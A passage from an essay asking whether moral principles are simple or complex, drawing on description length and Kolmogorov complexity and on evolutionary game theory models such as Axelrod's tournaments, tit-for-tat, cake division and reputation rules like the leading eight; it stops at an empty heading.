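# Are moral principles simple or complex? Description length and the evolutionary origins of morality

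## What it means for a moral principle to be simple

How simple moral principles are depends on how much someone would have to write down to specify what morality requires. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how ways of behaving spread through a population, have found rules only a few symbols long that keep simulated strangers cooperating and, in other models, lead them to divide goods fairly. On one view, such rules are the core of morality, and biological or cultural evolution arrived at them because following them is advantageous. On the opposing view, human morality grew out of many separate cues, motives and values, and nobody will find a short formula that reproduces it. Which of these views is right matters for explaining how morality could have evolved, and for whether a moral philosopher can reasonably hope to write down a complete theory.

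Take the rule "help those who helped others". Biologists call cooperation of this kind indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from third parties who know the helper's reputation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, lists it as one of two important mechanisms behind human cooperation, the other being direct reciprocity between partners who meet repeatedly. A programmer can write the rule in one line:

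`if has_helped[partner]: help(partner)`

Whether an act breaks the rule "do not humiliate people" depends on the circumstances. A manager who reads out a clerk's mistakes in front of the whole office probably humiliates him. A comedian who does the same to a friend at the friend's birthday dinner probably doesn't, unless the friend's new employer is at the table. To turn this rule into code, the programmer would need to define status, audience, consent and local custom, and each definition would require others.

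The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first rule is short only by leaving the hard part to a function defined elsewhere. A rule against humiliation can be written in one line the same way: `if humiliates(act): refuse(act)`. In a simulation, `help` means subtracting a cost from one player's score and adding a benefit to another's. Outside the simulation, it is much less clear whether lending money to a gambler or finishing a child's homework counts as help, and the one line of code doesn't settle it. So before asking which rule is shorter, one has to settle what language the rule is in and what the language already contains.

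### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a thing is the number of symbols or bits needed to state it exactly in a given language. A thing usually has many descriptions, some of them padded, so the useful figure is the length of the shortest. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made this precise in the 1960s by taking "description" to mean a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, that is, a computer able to run any program whatever:

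K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x

Here U is the computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is tiny. The digits of π look random, but a short program produces them too. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. For the rest, the shortest program does little more than contain the string and print it.

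That count does not settle whether morality can be compressed, because it concerns strings picked at random, and nobody supposes that moral verdicts are random. A more relevant result is that no program can take an arbitrary object and return its Kolmogorov complexity. A searcher can keep finding shorter descriptions but, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, generally cannot tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest. Anyone who thinks morality is simple could in principle win the argument by producing the short description, but their opponents can only point to a long record of failed attempts, which is evidence but not proof that no short description exists.

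The theory also has a way to handle background knowledge. The conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the computer receives y for free. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that free information never makes the task harder by more than a constant, since a program can ignore it. He also proves a chain rule. Up to a small error term, the cost of describing two things together equals the cost of the first plus the cost of the second given the first:

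K(x, y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x)

The ban on humiliation may well take only a few words to describe to someone who knows what an ordinary adult knows about people and social life. Without that knowledge, the description must also include whatever part of it those words draw on. Both description lengths are correct, and much of the disagreement over whether morality is simple comes from one side citing the shorter length and the other citing the longer.

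Background knowledge can greatly reduce the measured information content of a text. Kolmogorov (1968) set out his definition in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, which also reported estimates for Russian prose. Text constrained only by a dictionary and the rules of grammar carried about 1.9 bits per character. The estimate fell to between 0.9 and 1.4 when people who knew the language, the style and the subject guessed how literary texts continued.

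### Why the choice of language matters for short rules

It may seem that K(x) depends hopelessly on the choice of computer or programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that, for every object x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

To prove this, suppose the shortest program for x in the language Java is 5,000 bits long. We can attach it to a translator from Java to LISP, another language, to get a LISP program for x. The length of that program is 5,000 bits plus the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works from LISP to Java. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, read the constant as the length of an interpreter, the program that lets one language run on top of another.

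For large objects the constant hardly matters. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices of language would give answers differing by hundreds of bits, which is negligible for a text as long as *War and Peace*. He also thought the measure was useless for very short objects, and that it was meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, gives the extreme case: for any sequence, there is some machine on which that sequence has the lowest possible complexity.

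The famous rules of cooperation are about as short as Kolmogorov's examples. In game theory, a strategy is a rule that tells a player how to act. Nowak writes strategies with a one-round memory as four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only I did, only my partner did, or neither did. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, is 1, 0, 1, 0. If the numbers can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 such strategies, so specifying one takes four bits. With a two-round memory there are 65,536 such strategies, and specifying one takes 16 bits.

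Four bits are enough to specify tit-for-tat only because the notation already assumes that there are two players, that each has two moves, and that each can see and remember what the other did. The four bits pick out one strategy from those the notation allows, so they don't measure how much morality the rule contains. Comparisons within one notation still make sense, since a rule with a two-round memory does need more entries than a rule with a one-round memory. Researchers on reputation use a similar measure, the number of logical literals (yes-or-no conditions or their negations) in a rule. The invariance theorem does not justify comparing four bits of game notation with a sentence of English, because under the theorem lengths in different languages can differ by a constant, and a constant of a few hundred bits would be far larger than the four bits themselves.

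The interpreter of a moral principle stated in English is a person who grew up speaking the language. "Help", "person" and "harm" can be single words because speakers share a great deal of knowledge about what they cover. A defender of simplicity can fairly reply that people need most of this knowledge anyway to trade, gossip and raise children, and that every moral rule uses the same vocabulary, so the full length of its definitions shouldn't be counted again for each rule. I think this reply works for most everyday uses of a word like "person", but less well for "humiliate". If deciding whether an act humiliates someone already involves deciding whether it treats him worse than he is entitled to, then the definition of "humiliate" contains part of the moral theory, and a measure of the theory's length that leaves out the definition leaves out that part.

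### Five things that might be short or long

People who call morality simple or complex do not always have the same object in mind. At least five candidates turn up in the literature:

- the evolutionary process, meaning variation, selection and the payoffs that drive them
- the dispositions that people inherit, such as a readiness to feel guilt or to resent cheats
- a moral rule as someone states it in words
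- the full set of verdicts, covering every case the rule or the person might meet
- everything people value, including much that nobody regards as a duty (the philosopher William Frankena's list of such things runs from health and truth to adventure)

The length of a list of verdicts tells us little about the length of the rule behind it. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe every possible act. There are then 1,048,576 kinds of act, and a table of verdicts needs a row for each. But the rule "forbid any act with feature seven" fills in the whole table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is small, because a short program containing the rule and a loop can print it. Bédard gives a more extreme example, a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). A tower of five twos is a number with 65,537 binary digits, but a short program can compute it from little more than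 the number five. A long list of moral verdicts is therefore evidence of complexity only if it is also irregular, with exceptions that no short rule predicts.

A short evolutionary process does not guarantee simple dispositions either. In Nowak's model, a player occasionally picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise, the player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies it with a probability that increases with the role model's payoff relative to the player's own. A short program can describe this process, but the program draws on random numbers, and real evolution drew on mutations, migrations and changes of climate. Kolmogorov pointed out that a very short program can define a very large set, almost every member of which is complex. A few lines of code can list all strings of a million bits, but specifying one of them typically takes about a million more bits. If human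 dispositions are one of a great many outcomes that evolution might have produced, we can't infer how complex they are from the shortness of the process. But if selection pushes most histories towards the same outcome, chance adds little complexity, and the dispositions may be nearly as simple as the process. Which of these is true is an empirical question.

Simple dispositions can also produce complex verdicts. A child born with only a tendency to copy respected adults would end up with verdicts as intricate as the local customs, since the customs supply the missing information. One can also consistently hold that there are few rules of right conduct but many things worth wanting. A short list of prohibitions can leave people free to pursue friendship, music and mathematics even if it describes none of them.

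A rule's length is also different from the work of applying it. "Do whatever has the best consequences" is short, yet following it to the letter could mean comparing more courses of action than anyone has time to examine. Stenseke (2023) studies this problem in detail in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Kolmogorov likewise saw that his own measure ignores running time, so some objects have very short programs that would take an absurdly long time to finish.

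### The donation game

Most of the evidence for short moral rules comes from models built on one small game, the donation game. A player may pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. The 2026 paper *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* describes it as a simplified form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and common interest. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are as follows.

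| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Player refuses | b = 3 | 0 |

Refusing leaves the player better off by c, whatever the partner does. But each player gets 2 if both help and 0 if both refuse.

To find out what happens in a population, modellers often use the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. If x is the share of helpers, W the average success of a helper and W̄ the average success of everybody, then

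dx/dt = x(W − W̄) / W̄

The equation assumes a very large population whose members meet at random. Suppose everyone starts with a baseline success of 5 and 90 per cent of the population help. A helper's success averages 5 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 6.7, a refuser's averages 7.7, and the population average is 6.8. After one generation, the share of helpers falls from 90 per cent to 0.9 × 6.7 / 6.8, or about 88.7 per cent. Refusers always do better than helpers by 1, so the share of helpers keeps falling towards zero, and average success falls towards the baseline of 5.

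These models don't require genes, because "evolution" in them can equally mean a change in beliefs and norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. In cultural settings, the same equation describes people who imitate actions that do better than their own, according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). So a rule that spreads in such a model could be inherited, learned or both.

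The other standard tool is a test that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. Write π(A|B) for the payoff of playing A against B. Strategy S is stable if, for every alternative M, one of two conditions holds:

- π(S|S) > π(M|S), so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
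- π(S|S) = π(M|S) and π(S|M) > π(M|M), so that the newcomer does equally well against the residents but worse against its own kind.

In a single round of the donation game, refusing passes the test because a lone helper among refusers gets −1 while the others get 0. Unconditional helping fails because a lone refuser among helpers gets 3 while the others get 2.

Both tools work from a list of strategies that the modeller has drawn up. Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, and a strategy counts as stable only against the others on the list. So when a simulation reaches cooperation through a very short rule, the description must also include the list and the payoffs. If the list contains only "help" and "refuse", refusal wins. Cooperation requires at least one more strategy, one that bases help on the partner's past behaviour.

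## Short strategies that produce cooperation and fair division

Tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, which is about the simplest way to base help on a partner's past behaviour. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984) describes a tournament of programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same partner. Game theorists submitted fourteen programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, for 200 moves a game. On each move, two players who both cooperated got 3 points each, and two who both defected (refused to cooperate) got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Two players who cooperated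 throughout a game would therefore score 600 points each. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest program in the tournament, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. It averaged 504 points a game.

Axelrod found that a program's length did not explain how well it did. Unlike the rest, the top eight programs were "nice", meaning that they never defected first, at least until the last few moves. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others scored 401.

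He then published his analysis and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, and the contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. The games now ended at random, so nobody could plan a defection for the last move. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, but only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again. On average, short programs again did no better than long ones. The tournaments therefore show that a very short rule can win, which is surprising given that the least complex program came last in a computer chess championship of the time. But they give no reason to think that shortness itself helps.

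Axelrod's tournaments also show how much a rule's success depends on its opponents. Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving strategy that defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th, partly because a program called TESTER exploited it by defecting every other move. Axelrod also simulated later generations in which successful programs became more common. One exploitative program, which had finished eighth, did well for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then died out along with them. Tit-for-tat was still the most common program after 1,000 generations.

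A later tournament changed the ranking. *A new preprint* (2025), a post announcing *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), describes a tournament with every strategy available to the researchers, which they believe is by far the largest of its kind. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen were sophisticated strategies trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. This is evidence against the view that the shortest rule scores highest. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a short rule is enough to keep cooperation going, because a strategy can do that without coming first.

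### The chance of another round

Suppose two people play the donation game, and after each round there is a chance w that they will play another. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time, so each can expect

(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − w)

A player who always refuses gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant refusal if

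(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat does better than refusing against a tit-for-tat player only if the chance of another round exceeds one-third. If the chance is one-half, a tit-for-tat player can expect 4 points and a refuser 3. If it is one-quarter, the tit-for-tat player can expect 2.67 points and the refuser still 3.

Because tit-for-tat reacts only to the other player's last move, Axelrod could prove that no strategy does better against it than mutual help unless constant refusal or alternating between refusing and helping does. In the donation game, alternating earns (b − wc)/(1 − w²), which beats mutual help only if w is below c/b. This is the same threshold as for constant refusal, so no strategy can beat mutual help against tit-for-tat when w is at least c/b.

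Getting cooperation started is harder, since a population of refusers is stable too. A lone tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 point in the first round of each game and never gets it back. But if a few arrive together and w is 0.9, they can expect 20 points from each game with one another. They then earn more than the refusers' zero as long as just under 5 per cent of their games are with each other. Axelrod arrived at about the same figure using his tournament payoffs. But he also proved that if a single newcomer can't invade a nice strategy, a cluster of newcomers can't either.

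### What a mistake does

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. In the first tournament, for example, a program called JOSS played tit-for-tat except that, 10 per cent of the time, it defected after its partner had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat it first did so on move six. Tit-for-tat retaliated on move seven, JOSS retaliated on move eight, and the two took turns defecting until move 25, when JOSS defected unprovoked again. From then on both defected every time. They finished with 236 and 241 points, while steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

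Accidental defections have the same effect as JOSS's deliberate ones. Suppose two tit-for-tat players in a very long game each occasionally make the wrong move. One mistake turns mutual help into turn-taking, where one player helps while the other refuses, and they swap roles each round. The next mistake is equally likely to restore mutual help or to cause mutual refusal, which only another mistake can end. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual help, half in turn-taking and a quarter in mutual refusal. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player averages 1 point a round instead of 2. Making mistakes rarer doesn't improve this average, because the mistakes that restore mutual help also become rarer.

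One remedy is to forgive at random. Generous tit-for-tat always helps after the other player helps, and helps with probability g after a refusal. If g is one-third, an accidental refusal leads on average to only two more before someone forgives. Too much generosity invites exploitation. A player who helps a generous partner gives up c but raises the chance of receiving help next time from g to 1, which is worth b(1 − g). In a long game, helping is worthwhile as long as b(1 − g) > c, or g < 1 − c/b. With the usual numbers, g must be below two-thirds. In the four-number notation of the previous section, the strategy is 1, g, 1, g. It needs one more number than tit-for-tat, but any value well inside the range works, so g can be rough and take few bits to write.

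Another remedy, win-stay lose-shift, involves no randomness. A player repeats its last move after a good result (b or b − c) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −c). The strategy's code is 1, 0, 0, 1, the same length as tit-for-tat's. Here is what happens under each strategy when player A refuses by mistake in round two.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
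| Tit-for-tat, player A | helps | refuses | helps | refuses | helps |
| Tit-for-tat, player B | helps | helps | refuses | helps | refuses |
| Win-stay lose-shift, player A | helps | refuses | refuses | helps | helps |
| Win-stay lose-shift, player B | helps | helps | refuses | helps | helps |

Win-stay lose-shift is weak against constant refusers, because it helps them in every second round. With b = 3 and c = 1, it resists them only if the chance of another round is above one-half. It also takes advantage of unconditional helpers. If it refuses one by mistake, it gets a good result, so it keeps refusing. This stops a population from drifting into unconditional help, which refusers could exploit, though few people would admire the behavior.

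### Counting the states of a strategy

The four-number notation covers only strategies that remember a single round. A more general measure treats a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Always refusing takes one state. Tit-for-tat takes two, a helping state and a refusing state, and so does win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-two-tats takes three, because it must distinguish a first refusal from a second. Six bits are enough to describe a two-state machine, one for the move in each state and one for each of the four transitions. The earlier notation needed only four bits for tit-for-tat, but it left out the opening move.

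Counting states also helps with a technical objection to all these strategies. Tit-for-tat fails the previous section's test of evolutionary stability even when w is above c/b. Unconditional helpers do exactly as well as tit-for-tat players against both tit-for-tat and unconditional helpers, so nothing keeps unconditional helpers rare once they enter a tit-for-tat population.

Combinations of newcomers can undermine an established strategy. This can happen when a few tit-for-two-tats players and a few suspicious players, who refuse in the first round and play tit-for-tat afterwards, join a population of tit-for-tat players with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. A tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns refusing, and the tit-for-tat player can expect about 8.9 points. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the first refusal and can expect 17. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats players can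 both expect 20 points when they meet each other or their own kind, so tit-for-two-tats spreads because it does better against the suspicious players.

Any strategy that leaves nothing to chance (a pure strategy) is vulnerable in the same way if the game is likely to go on long enough. A variant can differ from it only in how it answers a move that players of the original never make among themselves. The two earn the same until a rare third strategy makes that move and rewards the variant's answer. Mistakes weaken the objection because they occasionally produce every move, so the variant's different answer affects what it earns.

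A penalty for complexity can also break such ties. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton review this work in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein analysed players who prefer the machine with the higher average payoff and, if payoffs tie, the one with fewer states. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 1992 that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy without a complexity penalty, but has some with this tie-break.

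Tit-for-tat does not benefit from a tie-break that favours the simpler of two machines with equal earnings. Two tit-for-tat players never enter the refusing state, so a one-state machine that always helps earns just as much against tit-for-tat and is simpler. Once such machines are common, refusers can exploit them. To survive the tie-break, a machine has to use all its states when it plays a copy of itself. Win-stay lose-shift does this if it starts by refusing. Two copies refuse each other once and then help for ever, which gives each an average of 2 points a round in an endless game. Against this machine, constant refusal averages 1.5 and constant help averages −1, so neither one-state machine can replace it.

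Other ways of penalizing complexity make cooperation harder to sustain. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Banks and Sundaram found in 1990 that if machines are also penalized for the number of different states each state can lead to, only the equilibria of the one-round game remain stable, which in the donation game means that both players refuse. In simulations by van Veelen and García in 2019, higher complexity penalties made cooperation less frequent. These results count against the idea that a general pressure towards simplicity explains cooperation. The shortest strategies are unconditional, and among those, always refusing wins. A conditional strategy can spread only if its extra state raises its payoff by more than the complexity penalty.

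### Too many stable outcomes

Short strategies can sustain much besides cooperation. According to the folk theorem of repeated games, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if players are likely enough to meet again and each gets more from it than he could secure alone. Suppose Ann helps Bob in every round, and Bob helps Ann in every second round. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann averages 0.5 points a round and Bob averages 2.5. Ann would get nothing if the arrangement broke down, so the threat of ending it is enough to keep her helping.

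The rule that enforces this arrangement is very short: keep to the arrangement as long as the other person does, and otherwise refuse for good. But the same rule would enforce a fair arrangement equally well, so a full description of people's morality has to include which arrangement they follow as well as the rule.

Punishment widens the range of outcomes further. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 argument about "moralistic" strategies, which punish both people who break a rule and people who fail to punish rule-breakers. Such strategies can stabilise any behaviour that leaves each person at least as well off as he could make himself alone, whether or not it benefits the group. DiGiovanni and colleagues think a penalty for complexity would rule out some of these outcomes. A moralistic player has to recognise what counts as obedience and punishment in every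 game. Where obeying is only slightly better than being punished, a simpler strategy can invade because it avoids the penalty for that complexity.

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a penalty for complexity shapes a group's norms. Group members choose among several roles, some of which are necessary but bring low payoffs. A norm is a table that sets how much the holders of each role reward or punish the holders of every other. The program repeatedly changes the table at random and keeps each change that improves the group's score, which is the average payoff minus a penalty for every rule in the table. With this penalty, independent runs converged on simpler norms. Yaman and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that children and immigrants learn simple norms more easily. That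 is plausible, but the simulation assumes this pressure toward simplicity, so it cannot show how strong the pressure is in real societies. They also accept that more complex norms can generally fit local conditions better, so the balance between simplicity and local fit could vary.

### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary models in the 1990s to ask why people so often regard an even split as fair. In his best-known example, two players each demand a share of a cake. Each gets what they demanded if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, and otherwise both get nothing. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, uses a version in which the cake is worth 10 and each player can demand 3 (meek), 5 (fair) or 7 (greedy). The row player's payoffs are as follows.

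| | Partner demands 3 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player demands 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player demands 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Player demands 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary game theory doesn't single out the even split. If both players demand 5, neither can gain by changing his demand, but the same is true if one demands 3 and the other 7.

If players in a large population are paired at random and a third of them make each demand, the meek average 3, the fair 3.33 and the greedy 2.33, against a population average of 2.89. Under the replicator dynamics, the fair share of the population rises in one generation from 33.3 to 38.5 per cent, and the greedy share falls to 26.9. With fewer greedy players, fewer of the fair players' bargains fail, so the fair gain still more in the next generation and eventually make up the whole population. Everyone then gets 5, while a meek newcomer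 would get 3 and a greedy one nothing. Volkov reports that most starting mixes end with everyone fair.

But some starting mixes lead to a population that is 3/7 meek and 4/7 greedy. Both types then average 3, because the greedy get 7 in the 3/7 of their meetings that are with the meek. A fair newcomer gets 5 when it meets a meek player and nothing when it meets a greedy one, an average of 2.14. If the greedy become more numerous, they meet one another more often and earn less than 3, so their share falls back. The mix is wasteful because about a third of all meetings are between two greedy players, who both get nothing. A modest number of fair players could not take over either. If they made up a tenth of the population and the rest stayed in the same proportions, they would average 2.43, against 3 for the meek and 2.7 for the greedy.

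Fair newcomers do better if people meet their own type more often than they would by chance. If a share r of each person's meetings is with their own type and the rest are random, the meek and the greedy can still settle into a mix in which both earn 3, with more of the meek than before. A fair newcomer to that population earns 5r + 15/7, which exceeds 3 when r is above 6/35, or about 17 per cent.

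People who mostly deal with their neighbours, and copy them, will often meet their own type without trying to. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander, whose 2007 book *The Structural Evolution of Morality* builds on Skyrms's work, studied players who interact only with their neighbours on a network and typically imitate the most successful one. When Volkov ran the cake game on a similar network, the whole population was again likely to end up dividing the cake fairly.

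Alexander also explains why the rules people follow should be short. According to Veit's *Modeling Morality*, he argues that people cannot work out the best action in every situation, so they rely on rules of thumb, and that rules such as splitting evenly and cooperating tend to serve them well over a lifetime. Such rules save effort by excluding some options from consideration. For example, a person kept awake by a barking dog never thinks of poisoning it. Alexander concedes that someone might follow these rules without any moral motive, but the view that moral principles are simple needs only an explanation of the behaviour, which his account provides.

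"Demand half" is a short rule partly because fairness is easy to define in the cake game, where both players have the same options and a slice is worth the same to each. Volkov also discusses work by the philosopher Justin Bruner on a harder case. Two musicians, Matthew and Luke, each want to play while the other is silent. If only Matthew plays, he gets 4 and Luke gets 3. If only Luke plays, Matthew gets 3 and Luke gets 4. If both play at once, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 1.

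In some of Bruner's models, the population tends towards the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If both play when there is no agreement, the product is 4 × 2 = 8 when only Matthew plays and 3 × 3 = 9 when only Luke does, so under the Nash solution Matthew never plays. The total payoff is 7 either way, so maximising the total doesn't favour either outcome. In another of Bruner's models, where players first bargain over which options to consider, the analysis favours the solution with the largest total. Both formulas are short and each looks like a kind of fairness, but the models differ on which one evolution would favour.

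### One preference for many games

People also face many kinds of situations, and a separate rule for each would make a long list even if every rule were short. Facing several games at once can also change which strategies evolve. Volkov cites a 2008 model by Kevin Zollman in which fair division sometimes evolved more readily when two games were combined than in either game alone.

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when it is cheaper to have one general preference than a list of rules. In their main example, each player chooses a level of effort, a, and receives

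a(κa′ + m − a)

where a′ is the partner's effort and m is a constant. If κ is positive, each player's effort benefits the other, and if κ is negative, it harms the other. A player with a general preference maximises his own payoff plus α times the partner's. A positive α makes him altruistic and a negative α makes him spiteful.

Earlier models had found that such preferences can evolve because other people know about them and adjust. The stable value of α is κ/(2 − κ), which is one-third when κ = 0.5 and m = 1. Two such altruists earn about 0.47 each, compared with 0.44 for two selfish players. But those models left out players who commit to a fixed level of effort and ignore what the partner wants. When DiGiovanni and colleagues included them, no strategy was evolutionarily stable. They then added a penalty for working out the best response to each partner. With even a tiny penalty, the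 only stable strategy in a single game was to commit to the level of effort that two selfish players would end up choosing. So if life consisted of one game, the simplest strategy would win, and the players using it would be indifferent to other people.

When there are several games, a player with a separate rule for each one incurs a complexity penalty for every different action on his list, so a hundred games could mean a hundred penalties. A player with a general preference incurs one such penalty, for the number α, plus a fixed penalty for the ability to work out best responses. He loses some payoff because one α will not suit every game perfectly, but this loss may be smaller than the penalties he avoids.

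DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this with populations of ten players who faced two games with different values of κ. When the penalty per action was high enough, the populations nearly always ended up with a general preference. The exceptions were when the two games were almost identical or one of them was rare, because a single fixed action then did well enough in both. To get these results, they set the penalty per action at 100 or 200 times the penalty for working out best responses, which they admit might look unrealistically large. They argue that a player develops the ability to optimise once, but has to learn each special rule and recognise when it applies.

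This is perhaps the most promising argument for simplicity in the evolutionary literature, because it gives a reason why a short principle might replace a long list. But the principle is short only for a player who can already predict how others will act and calculate the best reply. The preference that evolves also need not be kind. When the two games occurred equally often and had κ of 0.5 and −0.5, the population became mildly altruistic. When one game had a strongly negative κ and the other a weakly positive one, spite evolved once the harmful game made up about a tenth of all play. In another set of simulations, nine-tenths of the games were harmful, and the preference that spread through the population gave players nearly the lowest total payoff of any outcome.

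## Reputation rules, counted and measured

Tit-for-tat works only if the same two people keep meeting. Yet people give directions to tourists and return wallets to strangers they will never see again. Indirect reciprocity can explain this kind of help. Carol may help Ann, with whom she has never dealt, after hearing that Ann helped Bob. Researchers who model this process write a society's standards of conduct as a table of zeros and ones. They can then count the possible standards, test every one and measure how long each is. This is the most direct measurement of moral complexity in the evolutionary literature.

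### Assessment rules as truth tables

In the standard model, a program repeatedly draws two members of a population at random, a donor and a recipient, to play the donation game. The donor either helps the recipient or refuses. An observer then gives the donor a good or bad reputation and shares it with everyone else. An assessment rule defines which acts earn a good reputation. This rule and the donors' strategy together make up a moral system.

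The simplest assessment rules, called first-order rules, depend only on what the donor did. The best known is image scoring, under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. A first-order rule assigns a good or bad reputation to each of these two actions, so there are 2² = 4 such rules.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of image scoring. Suppose donors help only recipients with good reputations. A donor who refuses a bad recipient follows the strategy but loses his own good reputation by doing so, so he would do better to help everybody. Once people help indiscriminately, constant refusers can exploit them. Observers therefore need some way to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

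Second-order rules provide this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. They cover four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Here are three of them, with the donor's new reputation in the last three columns.

| Donor's act | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
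| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Under simple standing, a donor may treat a bad recipient as he likes, but under stern judging he has to refuse to help, because he loses his good reputation if he helps a bad person.

A third-order rule also depends on the donor's own reputation before he acted. That doubles the table to eight rows and gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A fourth yes-or-no fact doubles the table again, to 16 rows, and gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

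### Eight successes among 4,096

In 2004 the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested all the third-order rules in the donation game. A donor could consider his own reputation and the recipient's, which makes four combinations and so 16 strategies. Pairing each strategy with each of the 256 assessment rules gave 4,096 moral systems. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that kept almost everybody cooperating and that no rare alternative strategy could invade. Later researchers call these the leading eight.

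*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives the tables for all eight rules. These are the verdicts all eight share, with "open" where they differ.

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Verdict if he helps | Verdict if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Open | Good |
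| Bad | Bad | Open | Open |

All eight rules agree on five of the eight verdicts. The other three verdicts can be filled in 2³ = 8 ways, and each way gives a successful rule. The verdicts determine the strategy. Everyone helps good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. A bad donor who meets a bad recipient helps only if helping would restore his good reputation and refusing would not. Specifying one of the 4,096 systems takes 12 bits, and requiring the system to succeed fixes nine of those bits.

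People should help those with a good reputation, and anyone who refuses to do so loses his own. Someone with a good reputation may refuse to help someone with a bad one without penalty, and someone with a bad reputation can recover by helping someone with a good one. This rule is short, and nobody had to assume it, because the survivors of an exhaustive search shared it.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined each assessment rule on its own. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) let the rules compete by simulating 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own third-order rule. Within a tribe, strategies that earned more became more common. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's table then shifted, entry by entry, towards the winner's. Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b and tried several kinds of conflict. The same rule emerged every time, and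 they named it stern judging because one bad act ruins a person's reputation and one good act repairs it.

The tribes could have used the donor's own reputation, but stern judging ignores it. Pacheco and colleagues see this as support for the idea that simple rules tend to be the successful ones. But image scoring is even simpler, and it did much worse than stern judging in their comparison. Pacheco and colleagues also judged simplicity mainly by a rule's order, which is a crude measure because rules of the same order can differ a lot in length.

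### Counting the literals

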